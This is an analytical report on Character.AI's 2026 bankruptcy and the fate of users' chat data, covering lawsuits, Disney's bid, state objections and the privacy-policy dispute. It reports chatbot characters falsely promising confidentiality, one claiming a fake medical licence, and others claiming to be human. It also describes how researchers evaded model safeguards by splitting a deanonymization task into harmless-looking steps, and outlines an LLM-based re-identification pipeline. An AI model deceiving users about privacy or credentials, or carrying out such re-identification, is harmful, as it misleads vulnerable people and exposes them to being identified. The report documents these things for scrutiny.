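Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies and its two founders on 8 January 2026. It was the first lawsuit by a US state over harm from chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Most of the complaint concerns safety. It recounts the deaths by suicide of a 14-year-old boy and a 13-year-old girl after long conversations with characters, and cites the *60 Minutes* finding that the girl had mentioned her intention to kill herself 55 times. Chat logs can contain disclosures like these, so a family might not want a stranger to own them.

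The complaint's privacy claims are shorter. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that:

- the characters' friendly, human manner led children to disclose their names, ages, feelings and health problems
- the company stored and analysed those disclosures without parents' consent and used them to train its language model and earn subscription revenue
- it repurposed users' data after the fact to fine-tune the model, meaning to adjust it with further training, without their consent
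- it concealed its use of children's data for training.

Kentucky has to prove these allegations. The public version of the complaint blacks out material the company marked confidential, and the passages on training cite no internal document, so an outsider cannot judge how much evidence supports those passages.

The claim that Character.AI trained its models on users' chats is plausible, since the practice is common. Hengesbach and Winters cite a Stanford study of privacy policies, which found that six leading US AI companies train their models on users' inputs. Some let users opt out, but Character.AI did not appear to. In November 2026 this became part of the objection to selling the models as well as the chats.

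The claim of concealment looks weaker. In June 2025, 22 consumer, labour and privacy organisations complained about the company to regulators in every state and to the FTC. Their complaint, the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), argued that Character.AI's terms and privacy policy made it "crystal clear" that the company could use chats for product development or marketing. The groups had no reason to be generous to a company they were accusing. Kentucky could reasonably reply that a 12-year-old, or the child's parents, would learn little from a sentence in a privacy policy.

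Kentucky also relies on its new Consumer Data Protection Act, which took effect a week before the lawsuit. The Act treats data from "known" children under 13 as sensitive and requires a parent's consent. A company that accepts any birth date may be able to claim it didn't know a user was a child. Kentucky therefore has a stronger argument about children who gave their real age than about those who lied, although those who lied had even less protection.

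### Asking the "therapists" about privacy

Consumer groups tested what the characters would tell a user who asked about confidentiality. In the first published test, included in the June 2025 complaint, the Consumer Federation of America opened a chat with "Therapist", the service's most popular mental health character, with more than 46 million recorded interactions. The tester asked, "can i share private info with you and be assured of confidentiality?" The character replied that anything the user shared was confidential unless a subpoena or other legal process required disclosure.

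Hengesbach and Winters published a larger test in January 2026. They chose five of the most-used generic mental health characters: four therapists and one psychiatrist. One researcher played the same invented user each time, an adult with anxiety and depression who took antidepressants and was unhappy with their psychiatrist. Each test was a continuous conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages.

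In each conversation the researcher asked, "Are you going to share what I'm telling you?" All five replies promised confidentiality. One read, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." Three of the others ruled out sharing without the user's consent. The psychiatrist character's reply made exceptions for consent and for a risk of harm to the user or others.

The exceptions make the replies more convincing, because real clinicians work under similar ones. They also help explain the promises themselves, since the language model predicts what a character of this kind would say next, and real therapists routinely tell clients that sessions are confidential. A model that imitates a therapist well will therefore tend to make the same promise, whatever the company does with the data.

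Character.AI displayed a notice at the start of a therapist chat saying that the character was not a real person or a licensed professional. The notice disappeared once the conversation began. A line below the text box told users to treat everything the character said as fiction, which a careful reader might take to include the character's promises about privacy. Neither warning mentioned what would happen to the chat.

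Since October 2024, Character.AI had shown users a suicide-prevention message when they typed certain phrases. It could probably have used the same method, without much difficulty, to show a short summary of its privacy policy to anyone who asked whether a chat was private. Hengesbach and Winters criticised the company because their questions prompted no such message.

Five conversations are still a small sample, and the researchers chose popular characters rather than a random selection. They described the work as an investigation, not a comprehensive review. Even with a random sample, five promises out of five would be statistically compatible with a true rate as low as about 55%. The earlier test by the Consumer Federation of America adds some support, and different characters would likely give similar answers because they all run on the company's own models.

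Much of the evidence in the bankruptcy seems to come from the same small test. The reply that Smalley quotes from the Trustee's filing, beginning "Not without your explicit permission", matches the first therapist's answer in the January report word for word. The promise that Jones quotes from the states' notice is the second therapist's answer, which Winters's letter to the judge also used. Someone who reads all three documents could easily think they report three separate findings.

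### An output is not a policy

A chatbot generated the promises, and nobody at Character Technologies wrote or approved them. The company's actual privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' information in a sale.

A second experiment in the June 2025 complaint suggests that even a character's creator had little control over such statements. The Consumer Federation of America created a "Trauma therapist" character and specified in the description that it was unlicensed. When a tester asked about its qualifications, the character falsely claimed to have a North Carolina licence and supplied a number.

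The characters also make statements that are clearly not company policy, so not everything they say can be treated as policy. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips describes asking several companion chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. On Character.AI, a character that claimed to travel through time replied that she was, and an imitation of Oscar Wilde replied that he was "quite human".

The distinction affects whether the Bankruptcy Code requires an ombudsman. The judge in the 23andMe case would not count even assurances on the company's website as part of its policy, and a sentence that a language model generated in one user's chat is much less likely to count.

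But a company can be responsible for statements that are not its policy. Kentucky argues that the characters' words are the company's own product because Character Technologies designed and trained the system that writes them. It makes this argument mainly to avoid Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what their users post. The same reasoning would help a regulator treat false promises of confidentiality as a deceptive business practice, as the FTC did in its case against Toysmart. The consumer groups asked for an investigation on this basis in 2025.

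The promises are also evidence of what users expected. The Trustee wanted an ombudsman to look after, among other things, "any information users would reasonably expect to be private". Users who asked directly and were promised privacy had more reason than most to expect it, even if the policy was a more reliable source.

### What people tell chatbots

Studies of other users suggest that intimate conversations with chatbots are common. Hengesbach and Winters cite two examples. A *Washington Post* analysis of tens of thousands of publicly available ChatGPT conversations found that people "often shared highly personal details about their lives", though the sample may leave out some of the most private material because the conversations were public. The British government's AI Security Institute found that a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support.

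A 2025 study by Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, found that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion and 12% used one for emotional or mental health support. More than a third chose AI companions over people for some serious conversations. The Kentucky Attorney General cites these figures along with a study by the Center for Democracy and Technology in which 38% of students agreed that it was easier to talk to AI than to their parents. Surveys like these do not measure how much identifying detail people reveal to chatbots.

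Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and persuaded 244 of them to donate their chat histories. The donated chats comprised 4,363 sessions and 413,509 messages, or about 1,700 messages per donor. People who used the service for companionship tended to report lower well-being, especially if they used it heavily and disclosed a lot about themselves. People who volunteer their chats for research are probably not typical, and they may have held back the most embarrassing ones. But a buyer could still learn a lot about someone from 1,700 messages, even with the names removed.

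### Why removing names may not protect users

The usual way to make personal data safer is to delete direct identifiers such as names, email addresses and phone numbers. This works fairly well for a table of shoe sizes but less well for conversations, because identifying information may be spread through the text. A user might mention a sister's wedding one week, a broken wrist a month later and the name of a school the following year. None of these details would identify her to a stranger, but her classmates might recognise her from all three. Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology also told Smalley that AI makes it easier to infer sensitive traits.

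*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection the usual methods provide. It went beyond checking for names and measured whether someone who already knew a few harmless facts about a person could use them to learn something sensitive from the cleaned text. In one test, a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure service failed to protect 74% of the information in a collection of medical exam questions that describe patients. That percentage does not apply directly to chats, which are much messier than exam questions, but the same weakness is present because software that looks for names and numbers will usually leave in the story a person tells.

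The remaining protection used to be that nobody had time to read millions of conversations and look up the clues to who wrote them, but language models have largely removed that obstacle. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used interviews published by the AI company Anthropic, in which scientists told a chatbot how they used AI in their research. With ordinary models that could search the web, Li linked 6 of 24 interviews to particular scientific publications, which revealed the publications' authors and, in some cases, exactly which of them had given the interview. Scientists are easier to identify than most people because their work is online under their own names. But the attack needed only a few plain-language instructions, and Li avoided the models' safeguards by dividing the job into steps that looked harmless.

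Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the process for large collections of text. Their method matches people in one database with people in another in three steps:

1. A language model reads what someone has written under a pseudonym and extracts clues to identity, such as a job, a city or an unusual hobby.
2. A search program compares the clues with the profiles in the second database and picks those closest in meaning.
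3. A language model examines the best candidates and either accepts one or decides that none is good enough.

To check the answers, the researchers needed people whose accounts they could already connect. In one test they matched users of the technology forum Hacker News with LinkedIn profiles, using people who had linked the two themselves. In others they matched people across film discussion groups on Reddit, or split a person's Reddit history into earlier and later halves and tried to match them. At best, the method found 68% of the true matches, with 90% of its guesses correct. For 1,000 people, that would mean about 680 correct identifications and 76 wrong ones. The best method without a language model found almost no true matches at the same accuracy.

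Results could be worse on Character.AI's chats. Much of the text is fiction, and a model that takes it literally will search for a fictional character instead of the user. People who link their own accounts may also be easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous, and a teenager may have little public writing to match. On the other hand, people are likely to reveal more in a private chat than on a public forum, and models have improved since these studies. The research shows that a buyer could try to identify Character.AI's users at a reasonable cost, and that heavy users who talked about their real lives would be the most exposed, but it does not show that a buyer could identify most users.

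### How three details can single someone out

Only a few details are needed to identify a user. Suppose a seller removes the names of 12 million users but leaves their birth dates. Someone who reads a chat also learns the user's sex from a passing remark and their town from a complaint about the local bus service.

If the users' birth dates are spread over 20 years, there are about 20 × 365 = 7,300 possible dates. Suppose also that half the users are of each sex and that the town is home to one user in 1,000. The expected number of users who match all three details is:

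12,000,000 ÷ 7,300 ÷ 2 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.8

The birth date alone reduces 12 million people to about 1,640. Sex reduces them to about 820, and the town leaves fewer than one.

Even when the expected number of other matches is below one, a particular user has only about a 44% chance of being the only person on the service who matches all three details. If the user also mentions playing an instrument that only 1 in 50 users play, the expected number of other matches falls to 0.016, and the chance of being the only match rises to about 98%. To find the person's name, someone reading the chats would still need another source that contains the same details, such as a public birthday message from a friend.

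The calculation assumes that users' birth dates are evenly spread and that the three details are unrelated to one another. Neither assumption is quite true. Character.AI's users are probably concentrated in a narrower age range, and if all of them had been born within five years instead of 20, the expected number would be about 3.3. A university town has more users aged 18 to 22 than other places, which makes a student there harder to single out. False birth dates would also prevent some matches. But a place with 12,000 Character.AI users would be a fairly large city, and in a town with 120 users, the expected number falls to 0.008.

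A seller could make the data much safer by keeping only the year from each birth date, which would raise the expected number of matches from 0.8 to about 300. The chats are harder to fix because they contain many other details. Two more facts, one true of 1 in 50 users and the other of 1 in 20, would reduce the 300 matches to 0.3.

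## 12 to 26 October 2026: the bankruptcy, the Disney licence and the states' conditions

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt and a $20 million offer from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Disney wanted the company's technology and staff but not the chats, which could still be sold to another buyer. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general told the court what they would expect of anyone who bought the chats.

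### Why the company ran out of options

The company gave its users and the court slightly different explanations. In its public announcement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In a court application the next day, it put costs first and said that they, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it without enough cash to continue in its present form.

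The figures support the second version. A chatbot company's computing bill grows with every conversation, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out, so someone who chats for hours costs the company far more than someone who chats once a week. Both might use the service free, and a subscriber pays the same $9.99 however much they chat. The monthly figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relies on 404 Media's reporting of a sworn declaration about the finances by the chief executive, Colin Adams. The 2026 averages are eight-month totals of $56.1 million for computing and $19.7 million for staff, each divided by eight.

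| Item | Per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | about $7 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January to August 2026 | about $2.5 million |
| Subscription revenue, best month | $2.8 million |
| Revenue from all sources, best month | $5.3 million |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | $8–9 million |

The company had roughly halved its computing bill in two years, but even its best month's revenue would not have covered the smaller bill. $2.8 million equals about 280,000 subscriptions at full price, or 1.4% of the 20 million monthly users the company once reported.

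Adams said the company tried to close the gap by moving to cheaper chips, cutting staff, and adapting open-weight models, which other developers publish for anyone to use, instead of building its own. It also introduced advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Many employees left because they doubted the company would survive.

Legal costs worsened Character.AI's finances but were probably not the deciding factor in its bankruptcy. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company told the court its business was unsustainable even without them. This is fairly persuasive, since a company in this position has a strong incentive to blame its legal troubles instead of its business model. Koebler also treats the bankruptcy as an early sign of a collapse across the AI industry, but one company's accounts are not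 enough to support that claim.

The company had also lost its founders. In August 2024 Google rehired Shazeer and De Freitas, along with part of the research team, and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's language models. It is hard to tell how much this contributed to the failure, because Adams wrote that "at all times, Character has struggled with profitability".

The company still had about $59.4 million when it filed for bankruptcy, according to *Character.ai loses 66 of its 86 staff to Disney* (Rijo, 2026). That was enough to cover about seven months of losses at the August rate, but the company later cited its "limited liquidity" as a reason to hurry the sale.

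### The families' lawsuits and the states' investigations

The mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died by suicide filed the first widely reported lawsuit in October 2024. She alleged that a character had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. A second case, *A.F. v. Character Technologies*, followed in a Texas federal court that December. It also named Google, its parent company Alphabet, and Character.AI's two founders as defendants. Other families sued later.

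In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle several of these cases, including the one in Florida. The company said in its bankruptcy papers that insurers were reimbursing it for "certain legal settlements", though it did not name the cases in that passage.

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private lawsuits against the debtor. The company also asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, which generally means that people with claims must seek payment from the estate and cannot pursue the buyer. A family with an unresolved case would compete with other creditors for limited money, which selling the chats could increase. Protecting users' privacy could therefore reduce the compensation available to people the service may have harmed.

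The Florida lawsuit also led several states, including Illinois and Massachusetts, to investigate, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (*AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The states later told the court they had found possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law, including characters posing as licensed professionals, minors' exposure to sexual and violent content, weak age checks and misleading statements about safety. The states and the company tried to negotiate a settlement but "could not reach agreement" before the bankruptcy, Bot Mutiny reports.

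By then only Kentucky's attorney general had sued. Pennsylvania's medical board had brought a separate action on 1 May 2026, alleging that a character had claimed to be a licensed doctor. Unlike private lawsuits, government actions to enforce regulations can usually continue during a bankruptcy, although the government can't collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy process. The states therefore had more leverage than the families.

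### What Disney agreed to pay for

On 13 October the company asked the court to approve rules for an auction, with Disney as the stalking horse bidder. Disney offered $20 million for a perpetual licence to some of the company's intellectual property, together with certain legal claims. The licence is non-exclusive, so the company could still sell or license the same technology to someone else. A year earlier Disney had sent Character.AI a letter demanding that it stop using Disney's characters without permission.

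Rijo (2026) reports in *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company* that Disney would pay for the code used to train the chatbot, keep it safe and deliver its replies to users, plus nine patents. The app, the brand, the user data, the chats and the finished models would stay in the bankruptcy estate.

Disney valued the staff much more highly. It expected to spend about $180 million over three years on pay and retention bonuses for roughly 65 employees. It would pay them directly, so Character.AI's creditors had no claim on the money. Google's 2024 deal had a similar structure. Lawyers and investors call this an acqui-hire, in which a large company hires the people and licenses the technology without taking over the product.

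The departures also affected users. Of 86 full-time employees at the end of September, 66 had accepted jobs at Disney by 13 October. Eighteen remained on the payroll, six of them on the safety team, and the company expected only eight to stay through the case. Bradley had warned that a failing company may lose the staff who keep its data secure. A small team would also struggle with the work of a careful sale, such as finding children's chats in accounts registered to adults or answering a surge of deletion requests.

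### Why the chats were still for sale

The Disney agreement covers only the assets Disney wanted, which did not include the chats, but the company was offering "all or substantially all of its assets", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Other bidders could make offers for the rest, including the chats, and the company could designate additional stalking horse bidders for those assets.

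Whether the chats would sell therefore depended on which buyers came forward. A buyer that kept the service running would probably want the chats, because users expect their characters to remember them, and an AI developer might want the chats too. A sale to Disney alone would have included no customer data, so the Code's rule on PII would not have applied.

The company told users that it hoped another buyer would make an offer that kept the app running, but that otherwise "the platform will be wound down". Closing the app would not in itself delete the chats, which would remain the estate's property until somebody sold or destroyed them. Neither outcome was obviously good for users who wanted to keep their characters and also keep their conversations private.

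The company had little time to find another buyer. It had signed an exclusivity agreement with Disney on 18 September, and its investment bank, Houlihan Lokey, could not begin marketing the other assets until it expired. The motion proposed a bid deadline of 20 November.

### The states' notice of 14 October

The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a 28-page document the next day, which ran to more than 300 pages with exhibits. They attached Kentucky's complaint, the Pennsylvania medical board's petition and the complaint in the Texas families' case. A lawyer at the National Association of Attorneys General signed for 36 of the 40 offices, and the other four signed separately. The group included Democrats and Republicans, among them the attorneys general of California, New York, Idaho and Oklahoma.

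The document, titled "Notice of Interest and Reservation of Rights", did not ask the judge, Brendan Shannon, to take any action. A reservation of rights puts a party's concerns on record so that nobody can later argue that it accepted a proposal by keeping quiet. The states reserved the right to oppose the bidding rules, a sale or a reorganisation plan, to bring enforcement actions, and to request a consumer privacy ombudsman. Later in the month, they supported the U.S. Trustee's request for an ombudsman.

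Some of the states' publicity suggested stronger action than the notice, which did not oppose a sale. Nguyen (2026), in *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*, writes that Oregon's attorney general "took legal action", and quotes him opposing a sale of personal information "to the highest bidder". The notice's practical effect was to warn bidders that 40 regulators had a list of complaints about the business and might sue a buyer that continued the same practices. A sensible bidder would either plan to comply or offer less.

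The states said they intervened so early because the conversations were sensitive, many users were minors, particular features posed risks and bankruptcy cases move quickly. They also cited figures from Kentucky's complaint and the assurances that "therapist" characters had given users.

### Nine conditions for a buyer

Bot Mutiny and Rijo describe the conditions. The states wanted any sale to ensure that the service would:

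- check ages by some means beyond the birth date a user enters
- restrict open-ended chats for minors
- remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or lawyers
- have safeguards for users in a crisis
- maintain a privacy programme
- let users opt out of advertising uses of their data once for the whole account, instead of separately on each device
- train or fine-tune models on chats only in ways to which "consumers and parents validly consented"
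- give all users a chance to delete their data before any sale
- stop making misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human.

Many of the states' conditions concern how to run a chatbot service and would have little effect on a buyer that wanted only the chat archive. The conditions on training and deletion matter most for such a buyer.

The training condition could be very restrictive, depending on what counts as valid consent. The company's terms gave it broad rights over what users typed, so a buyer could argue that every user had agreed. But if a child's agreement to the terms is not valid consent, a buyer would have to find and exclude children's chats before training on the rest, and could not rely on the ages in the company's records to do so. The states also said that "traditional methods of deidentification" could not work on the most detailed chats, so removing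 names was not an easy alternative.

The deletion condition would fall mainly on Character Technologies, which would have to offer deletion before the sale. It would protect only users who requested deletion in time, and someone who stopped using the app in 2024 might never see the notice. The 23andMe ombudsman's approach, deleting data unless the customer consented, would have protected such a person. Deleting a chat also does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

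Character.AI had already stopped open-ended chats for users it identified as under 18, but the states sought conditions on minors because that restriction "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time". *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) also raises the possibility that a buyer might reverse it. A buyer that had just paid for a loss-making app would have a financial reason to bring back teenage users. A condition in the sale order would prevent this more reliably than a promise, but the states' conditions were not binding unless the judge or a buyer adopted them.

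### The objection of 23 October

On 23 October the states used one of the rights they had reserved and objected to the proposed bidding rules, which set the deadlines, what bidders may buy and what they must tell the seller. Objecting at this stage can be more useful than objecting at the sale hearing, because bidders base their offers on the rules. If they learn about limits on the chats before they bid, they can offer less, and the winner is less likely to withdraw later.

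The states had already told the court they were worried about speed, and the company proposed a fast timetable. It asked for a hearing on the rules around 26 October, with 13 days' notice. Bids would be due on 20 November, the auction would be on 23 November and the judge would consider the sale the next day. The company cited its monthly losses and the deadlines in Disney's agreement, which ran until 17 December at the latest.

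Under that timetable, the Code's seven-day minimum would have allowed an ombudsman to be appointed as late as 17 November, three days before bids were due. The ombudsman could have studied the company's privacy policy and the archive before the auction, but would have had only one day after it to assess the winning buyer and its plans for the chats.

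## 27 to 30 October 2026: the Justice Department's objection and the company's reply

The states had to object to the auction rules by 23 October, but the company gave the U.S. Trustee until 27 October, according to Rijo (2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*). The Trustee objected on 27 October, and the company replied the same day. Both accepted that Disney was not buying customer data, but they disagreed about whether Character.AI's privacy policy let the company sell the data to anyone else without a consumer privacy ombudsman.

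The company had the stronger legal argument, which was that the Bankruptcy Code did not require an ombudsman. But the Trustee had good reasons to want one, and the judge seems to have agreed with at least some of them.

### The Trustee's argument

The only signed offer left out customer data, but the Trustee argued that the data was still at issue because the company had put nearly everything it owned up for sale, including "the Character.AI platform and related customer data", as Bot Mutiny quotes the objection. Another bidder could therefore ask for the chats. Under the timetable then proposed, the last day to appoint an ombudsman fell before bids were due, so if the Trustee had waited to see who wanted the chats, it might have been too late to ask for an ombudsman.

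The Trustee then said that the company held users' names, email addresses, phone numbers, birth dates, locations, interests and payment information, along with their chats, photos and biographies. The Trustee added that this might include health information, and that users "include or previously included minors". Past use by minors mattered because the company still had their old conversations, although it had stopped open-ended chats for minors.

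The email addresses alone would make a sale of the whole platform a sale of PII. But the Code's definition of PII doesn't depend on how sensitive the data is, so the points about health and minors were stronger as reasons for a judge to choose to appoint an ombudsman than as arguments that the Code required one.

The Trustee's main legal point was that the privacy policy was ambiguous, because it allowed the company to "disclose" information in a sale of its assets but did not mention transferring or selling the information. The Trustee also noted that the company had updated the policy on 1 July 2026, while it was "apparently actively seeking to sell its assets".

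For that reason the Trustee wanted the company to "make a record regarding previous iterations of the policy", as Smalley quotes the filing. The record would cover whether the company had told users in earlier versions that it could transfer their PII in a sale or reorganisation, how it had informed them of changes, and whether it had given them enough notice.

Finally, the Trustee said the ombudsman would help ensure that any sale of sensitive material was consistent with the privacy policy, users' opt-outs and applicable law. This differs a little from the Code, under which a judge normally has to interpret the policy before deciding whether to appoint an ombudsman. The Trustee wanted an independent person to help interpret it. The Code does not require this, but it is sensible when the policy is unclear, because the judge would otherwise hear mainly from a seller with an interest in one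 answer.

### "Disclose" and "transfer"

The disputed clause is a single sentence headed "Business Transfers". The 1 July version allows the company to "disclose certain information" in connection with a merger, a sale of company assets, a financing, or an acquisition of all or part of the business. It also covers the negotiation and closing of such deals.

A company can disclose data without transferring it. If a bidder's accountants inspect a sample of user accounts to check that the company has as many customers as it claims, the company has disclosed information but still owns the accounts. If the bidder wins and the accounts move to its servers, the company has transferred them. On the Trustee's narrower reading, the clause might permit the inspection but not the transfer.

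The clause gives each side some support. It mentions financing, which fits the narrower reading because a lender may need to examine a company's records but does not normally take them over. The company's reading better explains why the clause also mentions closing. Closing is when the buyer receives what it paid for, so there would be little reason to disclose customer data then unless the buyer was getting it. The heading also supports the company's reading, though headings usually carry less weight than the text beneath them.

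An ordinary reader would probably interpret the clause as the company does. In *Business Transfer Disclosure*, ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, summarised an earlier version of the clause as meaning that a user's data "may be transferred to the new company" if Character.AI were sold. Smalley likewise reported that the policy allowed PII to be transferred in a sale, although the clause quoted in the Trustee's objection uses only the word "disclose".

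The clause covers only "certain information" without saying which, and this weakens the company's reading. A user could reasonably take it to mean account details and be surprised to learn that it included three years of conversations. The clause also doesn't mention bankruptcy, whereas 23andMe's privacy statement had done so since June 2022.

If the company's reading is right, a "sale of company assets" could mean a sale of the chat archive alone, to a buyer with no interest in running Character.AI. Unlike the FTC's settlement with Toysmart, the clause does not require the buyer to continue the service or to be in a similar business.

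### What changed in July

The update's timing looks suspicious because the company revised its policy only 103 days before filing for bankruptcy and could have used the update to remove a promise that made a sale harder.

However, the business-transfer clause seems to predate the July update. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* describes a version dated 27 August 2025, which the Internet Archive saved on 13 June 2026, less than three weeks before the update. That version also had a "Business Transfers" clause, under which the company "may disclose certain information" in connection with a merger, an acquisition or a sale of company assets. The Trustee quoted the same four words from the July version.

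The words the Trustee criticised were therefore at least ten months old when the update took effect, which makes it less likely that the company inserted them to prepare for the sale. Their age does not show whether the company changed something else in July, such as a promise elsewhere in the policy, or what it told people who joined in 2022 or 2023. The company could easily have answered both questions by producing the old versions, so the Trustee's request for a record was reasonable.

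In the policy, the company also told users that it did not sell their personal information "for monetary consideration". That sentence could help the Trustee more than the word "disclose", because a bankruptcy auction is a sale for money and many users would read the sentence as a promise that this would not happen. It counts under the Code only if it was in the version of the policy in force on 12 October.

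The company would probably answer that "sell" has a narrower meaning in privacy law. California's consumer privacy statute, for instance, counts transferring personal information for money or anything else of value as a sale, but exempts transfers in a merger, acquisition or bankruptcy in which the buyer takes control of all or part of the business. Companies often write their policies with such statutes in mind. The words "for monetary consideration" also allow the company to exchange data for other benefits, such as advertising services.

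California's exception fits a buyer that takes over Character.AI and keeps it running. It fits much less well if an AI developer buys only the chats, because the developer would not take control of a business. The sentence could therefore prohibit a sale of the chats alone even if it allowed a sale of the whole service. A specific clause about asset sales usually prevails over a general statement, which helps the company, but the case for an ombudsman is stronger if the buyer wants only the chats.

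### The company's reply

The company made four main points in its reply.

The company's first argument was that the policy in effect on the filing date permitted the sale and transfer of user data, so the Code did not require an ombudsman. Celsius had argued much the same in its own bankruptcy, without success, according to *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy*. 23andMe also argued at first that its privacy policies made an ombudsman unnecessary, according to Privacy Daily's *23andMe Seeks Appointment of Data ‘Representative’ in Bankruptcy Sale* (2025).

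The company also pointed out that Disney was not buying PII. This was true, and the Trustee had already accepted it, but the concern about other bidders remained. The company could have ended the dispute by ruling out the sale of customer data to anyone, but it was still looking for a buyer for the platform, which would be hard to sell without its users' accounts.

The company also wrote that it was very short of cash and could not support a much longer process. At its August rate of loss, a week's delay would have cost about $2 million, or a tenth of what Disney was offering. The cost was probably somewhat lower by late October, because most of the staff had left for Disney.

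This is a good argument only against a late appointment. An ombudsman appointed at the start of November could have studied the policy and the archive while the company's bankers looked for bidders, without delaying the auction. The longer the company resisted, the more likely an appointment was to hold up the sale.

The company greatly narrowed the disagreement with its last point, that it was willing to consent to an appointment "under appropriate circumstances" and was negotiating with the Trustee. It could accept an ombudsman without conceding that the Code required one. One obvious circumstance would be a serious offer for the customer data, since an ombudsman appointed earlier might spend the estate's money reviewing a sale that never happened.

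The company also tried to reassure the court about its use of data. It wrote that it did not share the content of chats for advertising, and that users in the United Kingdom and the European Union could opt out of having their data used to train models. Neither statement gives American users much protection in a sale. The first covers sharing by Character Technologies but not the company's own use of chats, and American users did not have the training opt-out described in the second. The Trustee asked for an ombudsman to check that a sale respected "any opt outs", but most of the people the states represented had never been offered this one.

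In its bankruptcy announcement, the company had told users that their data "continues to be protected under our Privacy Policy", but it was now relying on the same policy for permission to sell the data.

### The states' joinder

On 29 October the states joined the Trustee's objection. They had reserved the right to request an ombudsman two weeks earlier, and now said one was necessary. The coalition was still 39 states and the District of Columbia. According to Rijo (2026), in *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*, Florida separately supported the states' original notice but did not sign the 29 October document.

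In two paragraphs, the states adopted all of the Trustee's objection and their own notice, and argued that an ombudsman is needed whenever the property for sale may contain users' personal or sensitive information. This rule is broader than the Code's and would require an ombudsman in almost any sale of a consumer business. It might well be a better rule, but Congress did not adopt it in 2005.

The states also made a new point, that the sale motion did not make it "readily apparent" that the company wanted to sell its entire platform as well as the Disney licence. The motion was mostly about Disney's deal, which left out the chats, so a quick reader could conclude that users' data was staying where it was. This matters because the Code relies on people to object, and a user or regulator who doesn't realise the chats are for sale has no reason to tell the judge that selling them would break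 the law.

The joinder added little legal analysis, but it probably made the request harder to dismiss. Unlike the Trustee's office, which supervises bankruptcies, the attorneys general enforce privacy law, and they were already investigating the company. In the RadioShack case, the ombudsman achieved the most when regulators were also putting pressure on the seller.

### Should users have to opt in?

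Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology wanted more than an ombudsman. She told Smalley that customers should at the very least "have to opt into the sale of their data to the buyer". She argued that people agree to a privacy policy long before anyone considers a sale, and that agreement should not be the only protection for their most private conversations.

Saubestre also said that a buyer would be bound by the existing policy but could change its practices with users' consent, which some might give in return for incentives. An app could, for example, offer a month's free subscription to anyone who accepts new terms. This would count as consent, but a lonely user afraid of losing a favourite character is not in a strong position to refuse.

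Opt-in is more demanding than what ombudsmen usually suggest. *What is a Consumer Privacy Ombudsman* (2021), an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, says that a chance to opt out has become a common recommendation in their reports. Under an opt-out rule, the buyer gets the chats of people who do nothing, which it would not get under an opt-in rule.

Many users would do nothing. Character.AI had 21.6 million US accounts but only about 12 million monthly users worldwide. If both figures are right, more than 9 million US accounts would belong to people who no longer used the service regularly, even assuming that every active user was American and had only one account.

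A buyer that keeps the app running could manage an opt-in rule by asking users for consent when they next log in and deleting the chats of anyone who doesn't give it. For a buyer that wants the archive as training data, the rule would probably remove most of what it was paying for. Creditors would lose money as a result. But the characters had told some users that nothing would be shared without their "explicit permission", and opt-in is the only proposal that would keep that promise.

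A bankruptcy judge is unlikely to require the company to get users' opt-in consent before selling their chats, since the judge in the 23andMe case did not require it even for genetic data.

### Does an ambiguous policy prohibit a transfer?

The Trustee's argument about "disclose" is incomplete. The Code restricts a sale only if the company told people about a policy "prohibiting the transfer" of their PII. Even if the clause permits only disclosure, as the Trustee argues, it doesn't necessarily prohibit a transfer, so the Trustee still needs to find a prohibition somewhere.

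Courts and lawyers have usually looked for something fairly explicit. *What is a Consumer Privacy Ombudsman* describes the 2005 law as preventing a sale in "express violation" of a stated policy unless the court approves it. On that description, an unclear clause is not enough to prevent a sale. In the 2015 bankruptcy of SkyMall, which sold goods through in-flight catalogues, an Arizona court considered the company's privacy policy and denied the Trustee's motion for an ombudsman.

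*The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy* (Baxter, 2019) offers the Trustee some support. Michael Baxter was the ombudsman in two cases, including that of the Borders bookshop chain. Among the policies he singles out is one that "fails to disclose that the debtor may sell or transfer" customers' information. The Trustee said almost exactly this about Character.AI. The concern is sensible, because customers who have never been told about a sale will not expect one, but it is hard to find in the words of the statute.

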